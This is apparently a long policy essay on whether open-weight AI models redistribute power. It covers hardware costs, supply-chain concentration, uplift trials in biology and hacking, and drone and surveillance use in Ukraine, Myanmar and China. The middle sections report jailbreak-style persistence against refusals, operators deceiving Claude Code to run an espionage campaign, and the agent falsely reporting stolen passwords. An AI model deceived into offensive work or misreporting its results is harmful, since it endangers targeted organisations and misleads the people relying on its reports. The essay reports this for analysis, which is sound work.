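快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, estimates that the chips for Kimi K3 would cost about 17 million yuan ($2.4 million). That is about 266,000 yuan a chip, close to the Chinese price of the older Nvidia H100, so the two estimates probably assume different hardware. The chips would draw about 45 kilowatts, which would cost about $39,000 a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. This is small compared with the purchase price, but cooling, a suitable room and staff would cost extra.

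A smaller installation might work for a few users. 字母榜 says that Kimi K3 needs more than two terabytes of memory in practice, and eleven B200s provide slightly more than that for about $630,000. The additional chips Moonshot recommends presumably make the model faster and let more people use it at once.

The hardware needed to run a leading open model has become much more expensive. In early 2025 the chips for Llama 3.1 405B cost less than a tenth of the higher estimate for Kimi K3. DeepSeek released smaller versions of R1 for personal computers, but Moonshot released none for Kimi K3. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the best closed models within a year. Individuals can therefore still own a useful model, but it is further behind the best closed models than the headline figures suggest.

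Most users will pay a provider to run the model for them. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's price for that model as $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi K3 had cost $15 three months earlier. AISI's tests show how cheap an ability can become soon after it first appears. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and other providers may charge more or less.

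Lower prices let more people attempt a given task, including a harmful one. But a state that pays the same lower price can also run more copies, so lower prices alone do not change anyone's share of capacity.

### One agent or 27 million

An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself. If it wrote 50 tokens a second without stopping, it would produce about 130 million tokens a month. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's price, this output would cost $1,300, before any charge for the text the agent reads.

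Suppose also that 64 B200s can run 1,000 such agents at once, though the real number depends on the task and the software. The budgets below are also assumptions, and they cover chips but not buildings or staff. Kimi K3.1 Pro should need about the same hardware as Kimi K3, since Moonshot appears to have built it by training the earlier model further.

| Actor | Spending | Sets of 64 chips | Agents at once |
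|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $1,300 a month in rent | 0 | 1 |
| City or hospital network | $3.7 million | 1 | 1,000 |
| Mid-sized state | $1 billion | 270 | 270,000 |
| Large cloud company | $100 billion | 27,000 | 27 million |

All four have the same model, so if capacity is quality multiplied by compute, their capacities differ only because of compute. The cloud company has a hundred times the state's capacity, however many agents each set of chips can run. A better private model would increase its advantage.

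The table supports Amodei on the balance of power between a state and its citizens. Madison's calculation worked because each side's strength depended largely on how many men it had, whereas the number of agents a side can run depends on money. To match the state in the table, 270,000 citizens would each have to rent one agent, and three months' rent would total slightly more than the state spent on chips. The citizens would also depend on the companies that own the machines, and a government can give those companies orders.

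Large users save money by owning hardware instead of renting it. With these assumptions, an organisation that kept all 1,000 agents busy would recover the price of the chips in about three months. One that needed only ten agents would take more than 20 years, and the chips would be obsolete long before then.

The figures are more encouraging for the balance of power between institutions within a state. A household cannot spend $270,000 on a machine for GLM-5.2, but a parliament, a supreme court, a large newspaper or an opposition party might. They could use it to examine a ministry's software or prepare a legal challenge without telling the provider what they were doing. They would still have far fewer agents than the executive, but reviewing a document or a program may take much less work than producing it. Open weights can therefore help institutions check one another even where they do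 little to equalise power between individuals and the state, although a criminal organisation could afford the same machine.

### Who owns the chips

Moonshot's experience supports the claim that open weights move power towards chip owners. Three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines. Moonshot would gain users it could not serve, and cloud companies could sell access to a model they had not paid to train.

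Customers also gain some of that power. If ten companies offer the same open model, a customer who has a dispute with one can move to another. This protection depends on several independent hosts, preferably in more than one country.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026) measures how concentrated each stage of AI production is, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index on a scale that runs to 10,000 instead of 1. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. American authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

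| Stage | Largest shares | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | 19% for the largest provider | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three companies | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% for the top three companies | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% for one company | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% for TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
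| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% for ASML | About 10,000 | 1 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% for China | 9,804 | 1 |

One company also supplies about 86 per cent of AI chips, and that share alone implies a concentration index of at least 7,396. Open weights add competition among models, which are already the least concentrated stage of the supply chain. They don't directly reduce concentration in memory, packaging or chipmaking machines.

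The two lowest scores are also the least reliable. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many providers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejects OpenRouter as a data source because it has a limited range of models and users. The cloud figure measures revenue, so it leaves out chips that laboratories and governments keep for their own use. An index based on who controls the world's AI chips could look quite different.

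A high score also does not mean a supplier can coerce anyone immediately. The Dutch company ASML could limit future chip production by refusing to sell its machines, but it cannot switch off chips that already work in someone else's data centre. A cloud company has a lower score but can close a customer's account the same day, so it is the more immediate threat to a government that rents its compute.

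The early stages of production matter more for power between states. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, because he thinks China cannot build stronger models than America without them. The policy would also handicap some of Anthropic's competitors. China has leverage too, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. Chips contain so little gallium that a higher price would barely affect their cost, but manufacturers that could not get any would have to stop production.

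Power over models and power over hardware have moved in different directions. For models created in the year to August 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 17.1 per cent of downloads to Chinese organisations and 15.8 per cent to American ones. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI alone accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of all downloads. By July 2026, Chinese models made up about 66 per cent of use on OpenRouter. But factories in Taiwan made 92 per cent of the most advanced chips. China can supply a model to much of the world while lacking the hardware to run as many copies of it as its rivals can.

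### When an older model is enough

Supporters of open weights could accept all these figures and reply that many tasks need only a model that is good enough. A union translating its leaflets or a hospital sorting its records gains little from a better model once the work is accurate. AISI counts privacy and permanence among the benefits of open weights, and a downloaded copy offers both even if the model is not at the frontier.

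*Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the US government pulled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, leaving customers with no copy to use. By December, Amazon's Ergo had matched the score that Fable 5 reached 177 days earlier. Anyone with enough chips could then run their own copy of an American model of roughly that standard, and no official could recall it. For a company or a foreign government that fears losing its supplier, that security may be worth a six-month delay. A customer who rents Ergo from a cloud company is less protected against losing access.

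The reply is weaker when two sides are competing directly. A newspaper could use an older model to search its computers for known spyware, but a security service with a newer one might write spyware that the older model misses. Landolt and colleagues estimate that a gap of one model generation is enough to change whether the attacker or the defender usually finishes first. Only defenders who can use the best closed models can treat the lag as time to prepare, which is how AISI describes it. Defenders who have only open models must wait for these to catch up, and may meanwhile face an attacker who has stolen a closed model or works for a government with early access.

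How good a model needs to be also changes over time. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models that signed the July letter, observes that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while open models make tasks cheaper once they are achievable. An opposition party might be able to review the government's budget with an open model today, but next year the government might plan with a system whose work the party's model cannot be used to check.

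Protection against a supplier therefore depends on developers continuing to release weights. Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep using it for as long as their hardware works, but it will not improve unless they train it further. If Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon stopped releasing weights and nobody replaced them, the lag would grow by about a month every month.

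## Who gains most in cyberattack and biology: trials and incidents

An open model that trails the best closed one by several months could still change who can break into a hospital's computers or make a dangerous virus. If AI mainly brings beginners up to the level of trained people, small groups become more dangerous. If it mainly makes trained people faster, the organisations that already employ many of them, above all states, gain most. Researchers call the improvement in people's performance "uplift" and measure it mainly with controlled trials.

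### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest laboratory trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them tasks that stand in for parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters off. The other half had only the internet.

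Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from a 76 per cent fall in the success rate to a 2.6-fold rise. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), and the group also got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical one by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

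The team had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the work proved much harder than expected. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also had no expert group, so it cannot show whether the gap between novices and experts narrowed. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with ten novices, also found no significant difference.

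The result may have been weak because laboratory work takes practical skill that text cannot teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But when researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reread the participants' conversations, they found that the models had often given wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that inexperience was never a strong barrier to misuse. The trial is therefore good evidence about the chatbots of mid-2025 but not about those of late 2026.

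### Better answers on paper

AI has helped novices much more with written and digital problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, some taking up to 13 hours. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95 per cent range 2.63 to 6.87). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone.

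Novices with AI in Zhang and colleagues' study also beat experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. On a practical virology test, novices scored 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with it, while experts scored 22 per cent. However, the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The result shows that AI can replace some training, but not that a novice with AI would match an expert who also has it.

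Studies suggest that AI helps experts too. In a 2024 OpenAI trial, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. AI raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a trial described in Anthropic's 2026 safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it. Even their best plans were not fully workable. On this limited evidence, AI narrows the gap between a novice who has it and an expert who does not, but may widen the gap when both have it. There appears to be no comparable trial with experts in a real laboratory.

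Novices often made poor use of AI's help. On a molecular biology test, novices using AI scored 25 per cent, while the best model working alone scored 49 per cent. If models become reliable enough for people to use the models' answers unchanged, expertise will matter less for written tasks, although someone will still have to do the laboratory work.

### Hacking with a chatbot and with an agent

A computer attack needs no laboratory, so a model can carry out much more of it than of a biological attack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND asked 157 people to attempt three simulated attacks from start to finish and gave half of them AI.

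On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences suggest that AI narrowed the gap between the two groups, but the gains in completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI gave them enough knowledge or confidence to keep going.

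Safeguards slowed some participants. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40 per cent of that half needed three or more further attempts. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, about 90 per cent of AI users gave no sign of trouble with safeguards.

The human participants in the hacking trial had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running models available to the public in April 2026. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

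For these tasks, the gap between novice and expert had nearly disappeared because the agent did the work. But the researchers operated the agent themselves, so they did not observe how well real beginners would use it. The target computers also had no defenders to notice an intruder and respond. Once an agent supplies the skill, attackers differ mainly in how many agents they can pay for, what they know about their targets and what they can do with the results, and a state has an advantage in all three.

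### What happens to skilled teams

Hacking competitions give another view of the effect of skill, because beginners and professionals attempt the same problems. In November 2025 the training company Hack The Box held a three-day contest in which 120 teams used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams worked without AI. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares teams of similar rank:

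| Teams compared | Problems solved with AI, relative to teams without it | Speed advantage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times as many | 43% |
| Top 10 per cent | 2.3 times as many | 186% |
| Top 5 per cent | 1.69 times as many | 312% |

AI made the most difference to how much weaker teams could solve and how fast strong teams could work. The best team without AI solved all 36 problems, four more than the best team with it. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) adds that lower-ranked teams with AI were 12.5 per cent slower than similar teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

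These comparisons are less reliable than a randomised trial. Teams chose whether to enter with AI, so the AI teams may have been more skilled or more committed to begin with. Among teams that solved at least one problem, the average solve rate was 27 per cent with AI and 16 per cent without, a much smaller difference than in the headline figure. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in advising companies to train their staff, because it sells them training.

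A smaller contest suggests why skilled people get more from an AI assistant. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes how 41 participants used one during a 24-hour university event. Experienced users gave it more technical detail and got better results, while many beginners repeated vague requests in the hope of a better answer. But some people with little or no hacking knowledge learned enough from the assistant to solve problems they could not otherwise have attempted. The study had no group without AI, so it cannot measure how much anyone gained.

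Tang and colleagues also ran agents on the same problems without human help. The best agent would have taken second place, at a cost of $96. People's poor instructions had often been the main obstacle, and an agent that plans its own work avoids that problem.

AI can bring an attack within reach or make it faster, and these two effects matter to different kinds of attacker. Someone who wants to damage one hospital needs to succeed only once, so the first effect matters more to them. An intelligence agency that can already carry out the attack gains more from speed, because the same staff can pursue many more targets.

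### When attackers and defenders both have AI

Most of these studies gave AI only to attackers. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) compared AI attackers with AI defenders in 23 contests of 15 minutes each. Two teams received identical vulnerable computers, and each team had one AI agent to attack its opponent and another to defend its own machine. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

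| Outcome | Share of 46 team entries |
|---|---|
| Attacking agent broke into the other machine | 28.3% |
| Defending agent repaired at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both, and no attacker got in | 15.2% |

Defenders seemed to have a clear advantage until the researchers required them to keep services running. Some agents had repaired a flaw but also changed unrelated settings and broken part of the system. Such a repair is not a successful defense if, for example, it stops a hospital's doctors from opening patient records.

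With that requirement, attack and defence did not differ significantly in success, but the data are compatible with anything from an attacking advantage of 22 percentage points to a defensive advantage of 14, so they do not establish that the sides were equal. The short matches left attackers little time for multi-stage attacks, while defenders started with full control of their own machines. People also had to redirect the agents at times, and one of the organisations behind the study makes the software that was tested.

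### OpenAI's estimate for an open model

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to estimate the worst that a skilled attacker could do after downloading the weights, rather than recruiting novices. They trained the larger model further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, then tested it.

The altered model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have slightly increased what open models could do in biology, but it did not substantially improve on the best of them. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

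This test is better evidence about strong actors than weak ones, because an attacker would need expertise and compute to repeat the training. Its result also depends on how well OpenAI's staff could bring out the model's abilities. That reassuring result applies only to one model and the alternatives available in mid-2025, and open models have since become better at hacking.

### Espionage with a hosted model

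In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. The operators had deceived the model about the purpose of the work. People still had to check the model's results because it made mistakes and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

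Claude was a hosted model, and Anthropic did not offer it in China. Keeping the weights private and restricting who could open an account did not keep out a capable state, but hosting let Anthropic notice the activity, close the accounts and warn the victims. The case is a weaker test of limiting access to chosen partners, because the public could subscribe to Claude.

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers mostly used models to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information and writing malicious software, and rarely used them for new kinds of attack. They also cite a ransomware operation from July 2026 as the first documented case in which an AI model carried out the whole attack. They expect attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term.

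### The PHP flaws

Defenders have also found serious flaws first. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported them after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

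By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Five days is a short time, and a careful intruder may go unnoticed for months. Still, the people who found the flaws told the developers, and large organisations had the staff to respond at once.

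### Why slow repairs become more dangerous

A software patch protects only those who install it. It also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw it fixed. Murphy and Stone argue that AI will speed up this process.

Suppose attackers need 60 days to turn a published patch into a working attack. One company installs patches after three days and another after 50, so both are protected in time. If AI cuts the attackers' work to five days, the fast company is still safe, but the slow one is exposed for 45 days. If AI also helps researchers find and fix twice as many flaws, the fast company gets safer software, but the slow one is exposed twice as often. Defenders as a whole may therefore gain while slow organisations lose.

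Such delays caused great damage before attackers had capable AI. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, which investigators attributed to North Korea, spread to hundreds of thousands of computers two months after Microsoft released a patch. It used a flaw that the US National Security Agency had known about for years and kept secret until hackers leaked it. The US government lost its exclusive access to this means of attack, and a rival used it.

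In the same year, the credit agency Equifax missed one old application when it installed an urgent security patch. Chinese state hackers got in two months later and took records on about 148 million Americans, and the company took 76 days to notice. An earlier audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete list of the company's systems. Better tools for finding flaws would not have helped Equifax, because it had already received a warning about this one.

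Murphy and Stone support their argument with examples, but they don't measure how AI has changed the number of successful attacks. Agents may also make repairs easier to install. But as the 15-minute contests showed, an agent can repair one flaw and break something else, so an organisation with few technical staff has good reason to be cautious about letting one change its systems.

### What trials and incidents can each show

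A randomised trial can isolate the effect of AI because it assigns access at random. But the tasks are short, and participants lack a real attacker's motives and face little risk. The results also become outdated quickly. RAND published its human trial in May 2026, the month after publicly available agents solved the same challenges.

Incidents involve real attackers and victims, but they lack a comparison group. The espionage group might have broken into the same organisations without Claude by using more people or taking more time. Anthropic chose what to disclose and published no technical traces that outsiders could use to check its account. It had an interest in showing that its monitoring worked and its model was powerful, although admitting that spies had misused the model could harm its reputation. Company reports also omit most misuse of downloaded models.

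Trials and incident reports are most consistent about skilled attackers. Strong teams worked much faster with AI in competition, and the companies' reports describe state groups using it for familiar work. The evidence on novices is less settled, especially in biology. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Those test results are a reason for caution, but they do not show that novices can now make such weapons.

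### From breaking in to making people obey

WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses, but it gave its creators little power over anyone. It locked files and demanded payment, and victims paid only about $250,000. Coercion works only if victims can meet the demand, the attacker can carry out the threat, and victims have some reason to believe that complying will end it. A ransomware gang that meets these conditions can extract money, but it usually cannot govern a city or stop a newspaper from publishing for long.

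Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attackers harder to identify. Anonymity helps a thief or saboteur escape punishment, but it is less useful to someone who wants lasting obedience, because people have to know whose orders to follow.

States can do more with stolen data than lone hackers can. A dissident's contact list has limited use for a lone hacker, but a security service can question, fire or arrest the people on it. AI that lets the service's existing staff search more computers and sort more messages therefore directly increases its power to coerce. Happe and colleagues report that groups with suspected state links have already used language models to discredit political activists.

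AI's help to novices mainly increases how much harm the weakest actors can do, while the speed it adds is most useful to governments that can act on what they find. None of these trials gave the same AI to a security service and to the people it watches, so they don't measure how much wide access would help those people protect themselves.

A small group could come closer to real coercion if it could shut down a power grid repeatedly and on demand. To do that, it would have to keep its access for weeks or months while the grid's operators tried to remove it. Most of the hacking tests used targets that nobody was defending, and the contests with live defenders lasted 15 minutes.

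## Cheap drones and cheap surveillance in use

Small armed drones and facial recognition have been used for years against people who could respond, so they provide a longer test than a 15-minute hacking contest. Writers often expect cheap drones to help the weak and cheap surveillance to help the strong. Both technologies spread through ordinary trade, so both governments and their opponents could adopt them.

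### Small drones in Ukraine

The typical weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that sends live video to its pilot, who drops a bomb from it or flies it into the target. In 2023 Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month, according to a British estimate cited in *Ghost in the Machine*, an essay on unmanned war in the Texas National Security Review. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) reports that Ukraine can now afford to make four million drones a year. One Ukrainian company makes more than 30,000 drones a month, while the United States makes 50,000 standard artillery shells in the same time.

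Davis calculates that the price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, would pay for more than 130 FPV drones. If one drone in ten succeeds, the money buys 13 hits, at over four times the missile's range. The comparison favors drones because it leaves out the cost of pilots and assumes that a Javelin hits only one target. But drone pilots can stay hidden in a trench, whereas soldiers reveal their position when they launch a missile. FPV drones reportedly account for half of Russia's losses of T-90 tanks.

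Experts estimate that drones cause up to 70 per cent of casualties in the war in Ukraine. Small Wars Journal's *Small Drones, Big Limits* (2025), by the retired US Army pilot Crispin Burke, gives reasons for caution about that figure. Ukraine was short of artillery shells and had lost many guns, so drones did work that artillery would otherwise have done. Neither side controlled the air, which let small drones take the place of manned aircraft. The number of casualties that would not have happened without drones could therefore be much smaller than the number drones caused.

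Cheap drones also fail often. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew them for Ukraine for six months, estimated that nearly 20 per cent never took off and that Russian jamming defeated about 30 per cent of flights. If the two problems are independent, about 56 drones in 100 avoid both. Most also lack night cameras. Both armies began to control some drones through long fibre-optic cables to avoid jamming. Ukrainian commanders reported waiting two months for cable, while Russia probably bought its supply from China.

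Drones have helped Ukraine resist a larger state, but Ukraine depends on taxes, factories, training and foreign support to get them to the front. Russia has all of these too, and it has adopted the same weapons. The war is therefore weak evidence about whether citizens could use drones against their own government.

### An air force for Myanmar's rebels

Myanmar is a closer test. In February 2021 its army overthrew the elected government, then killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests that followed. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) puts the army's strength at 350,000 personnel, with jets, artillery and income from oil and gas. Many of the new resistance groups had almost no guns or ammunition.

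They did have access to Chinese drones made for spraying crops and taking photographs. A farm drone suitable for combat cost about $3,000 in 2023, according to *The war from the sky* (2025), a report by ACLED, which records political violence worldwide. Young fighters learned from online videos and manuals. They printed parts and fitted the drones with small bombs. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the drones' rapid spread to commercial parts, openly available knowledge, informal networks that passed it on, and improvised production.

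ACLED dates the first reported drone strike by a resistance group to December 2021, and by mid-2025 it had counted more than 2,100 such strikes in over 600 places. The true number is higher, because ACLED counts several strikes on one place in a day as a single event and records strikes during a battle as part of the battle.

The largest gains began in late 2023, when three long-established ethnic armies launched Operation 1027 in the north-east. They had spent months buying drones, and Arnold estimates that they dropped more than 20,000 bombs on army positions. By the end of 2024, resistance groups had taken more than 40 per cent of the country. The BBC estimated that the army had stable control of only 21 per cent.

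Drones were only one reason the three ethnic armies achieved this. The armies also had experienced infantry and a joint plan, and they turned captured artillery on the next base. The drones let them bomb positions they previously could not reach from the air. Smaller groups had used drones for two years but captured few fortified towns, because they lacked ammunition and could not organise large offensives.

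### When the army had an answer

A Myanmar army officer told AFP that the military had been "very weak in technology" and had lost posts to drone bombs (Free Malaysia Today, *Myanmar military adopts anti-junta fighters’ drone tactics*, 2025). In 2024 the army copied its opponents' use of drones. It bought 2,000 to 3,000 farm drones from China, added first-person-view (FPV) drones, set up a drone directorate and obtained Chinese and Russian help with training and production.

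| Period | Resistance | Army |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2022 | Turns farm and camera drones into bombers | Relies on jets, helicopters and a few military drones |
| Late 2023 to 2024 | Uses drones in massed attacks and captures about a hundred towns | Loses ground, begins conscription and buys cheap drones |
| Late 2024 to 2025 | Loses drones to jamming and struggles to buy parts | Combines drones with artillery and aircraft, and retakes some towns |
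| 2026 | Jams some army drones and attacks supply helicopters | Replaces shelling with FPV drones in an area near the Thai border and continues air strikes |

The army also installed better jammers at almost all its major bases. A jammer blocks the radio link between pilot and drone, so the drone may crash, fly home or hover until its battery runs out. The new jammers covered four frequency channels up to a kilometre away, while most resistance drones could use only three. One small group in the Sagaing region lost seven drones and went back to fighting on the ground.

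At the same time, drones and parts became harder for the resistance to get. China restricted exports of both to resistance groups in late 2024, at the request of Myanmar's army. With border closures, inflation and a falling currency, the price of a farm drone rose to about $6,250. In DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025), resistance fighters and experts said the groups were losing their advantage and might be falling behind.

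Between June and August 2025 the army retook several important towns and reopened main roads. Arnold credits drones with part of this recovery, but much else had changed. The army had deployed possibly 70,000 or more conscripts, and China had increased its military aid. One of the three ethnic armies had signed a ceasefire, and none of them pushed far into central Myanmar after securing their home areas. Resistance groups also had to defend the towns they had captured, which gave the army's jets and artillery fixed targets.

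Even after this response, the army had not recovered most of the towns it had lost or large parts of the countryside by August 2025. When the resistance besieged the last army base in the town of Falam, the defenders kept their jammers on, and the attackers took the base with small arms.

*The Growing Drone Wars In Myanmar* (Kannan, 2026) describes a second, more dangerous phase of the drone war, after a first phase in which the rebels had the advantage. In July 2026, Thai police seized four FPV drones that a smuggler was allegedly sending across the border, according to Burma News International's *Thai Authorities Seize Advanced Drones Intended for Smuggling into Myanmar*. By September, the Arakan Army, one of the ethnic armies, was using its own electronic equipment to bring down government drones, including large ones that carried food to a besieged base, according to Burma News International's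 *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*.

Isolated bases remain a weakness for Myanmar's army. *Myanmar's resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone* (Midgard OSINT Review, 2026) argues that a drone costing a few hundred dollars can damage a helicopter while it unloads, but reports low confidence in each individual damage claim. Resistance officials told Karen News that in November the army switched from shelling to FPV drones in an area near the Thai border, after heavy infantry losses and after stray shells had landed in Thailand (*Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses*, 2026).

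The war in Myanmar therefore supports Orwell's condition that a weapon helps the weak only while the other side cannot counter it. The resistance had about three years before jamming and copying took away much of its advantage. It used that time to capture territory and still held most of it in August 2025. A temporary advantage can have lasting effects if the weaker side is organised enough to exploit it.

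Cheap drones also increased the harm Myanmar's army could do. ACLED counted at least 191 deaths in the army's drone strikes up to May 2025, at least 158 of them civilians. Jets and other aircraft killed far more. Militarnyi's *Myanmar Military Strikes Rebel-Held Areas, Killing 49 and Injuring More Than 90* (2026) describes strikes in late November 2026. Bombing can stop the resistance from running a school or clinic in a village, though it does not let the army govern there.

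### Pilots, conscripts and drones that steer themselves

In 2025 an FPV pilot needed about five weeks of training and could control only one drone at a time. If Ukraine used all four million drones in a year, about 11,000 a day, and each pilot flew ten a day, it would need about 1,100 pilots on duty. If software let one person launch and supervise 20 drones at once, 55 people would be enough. These figures leave out relief shifts, mechanics and everyone who makes or carries the drones.

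Automating the pilots would therefore shrink an army only slightly. *Ghost in the Machine* argues from the history of war that new machines repeatedly fail to remove the need for large numbers of soldiers. Myanmar's army fits this argument, since it adopted drones and mass conscription in the same year and needed the conscripts to occupy towns and guard roads.

But pilots matter beyond their numbers, because each one can refuse to attack. A ruler who needs 55 supervisors can choose them for loyalty more easily than one who needs 1,100 pilots. Replacing pilots with fewer supervisors would move an army partway towards the loyal automated forces that Forethought fears, even if most of its soldiers remained human.

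Autonomy could also help rebels. A drone that can follow its target for the last few hundred metres without a radio link is much harder to jam. Davis reports that some cheap drones in Ukraine already use AI to spot and track vehicles and to steer on the final approach. Rebels in Myanmar had willing pilots but lost their radio links, so this ability would have helped them. The army had more trouble finding willing soldiers, so it would gain more from software that replaces people.

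In 2025 the main obstacles to full autonomy were electrical power and target recognition. Davis calculates that a drone carrying a data-centre chip and a spare battery could run the chip for about ten seconds, so most drones sent their video to a computer on the ground. Burke cites an assessment that fully autonomous systems were probably years away, partly because software struggles to tell friend from enemy when both use similar vehicles. Poor recognition restrains only forces that care about hitting the wrong person, so an army that already bombs villages may accept many more mistakes than rebels who depend on the villagers' support.

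### Facial recognition and protest in China

A camera system needs no pilot and can identify thousands of people in a crowd. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies and found 28,023 public-security contracts. One contract with a police department in Heilongjiang province required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

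The researchers compared each prefecture (an administrative area centred on a city) with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that police were mostly responding to it.

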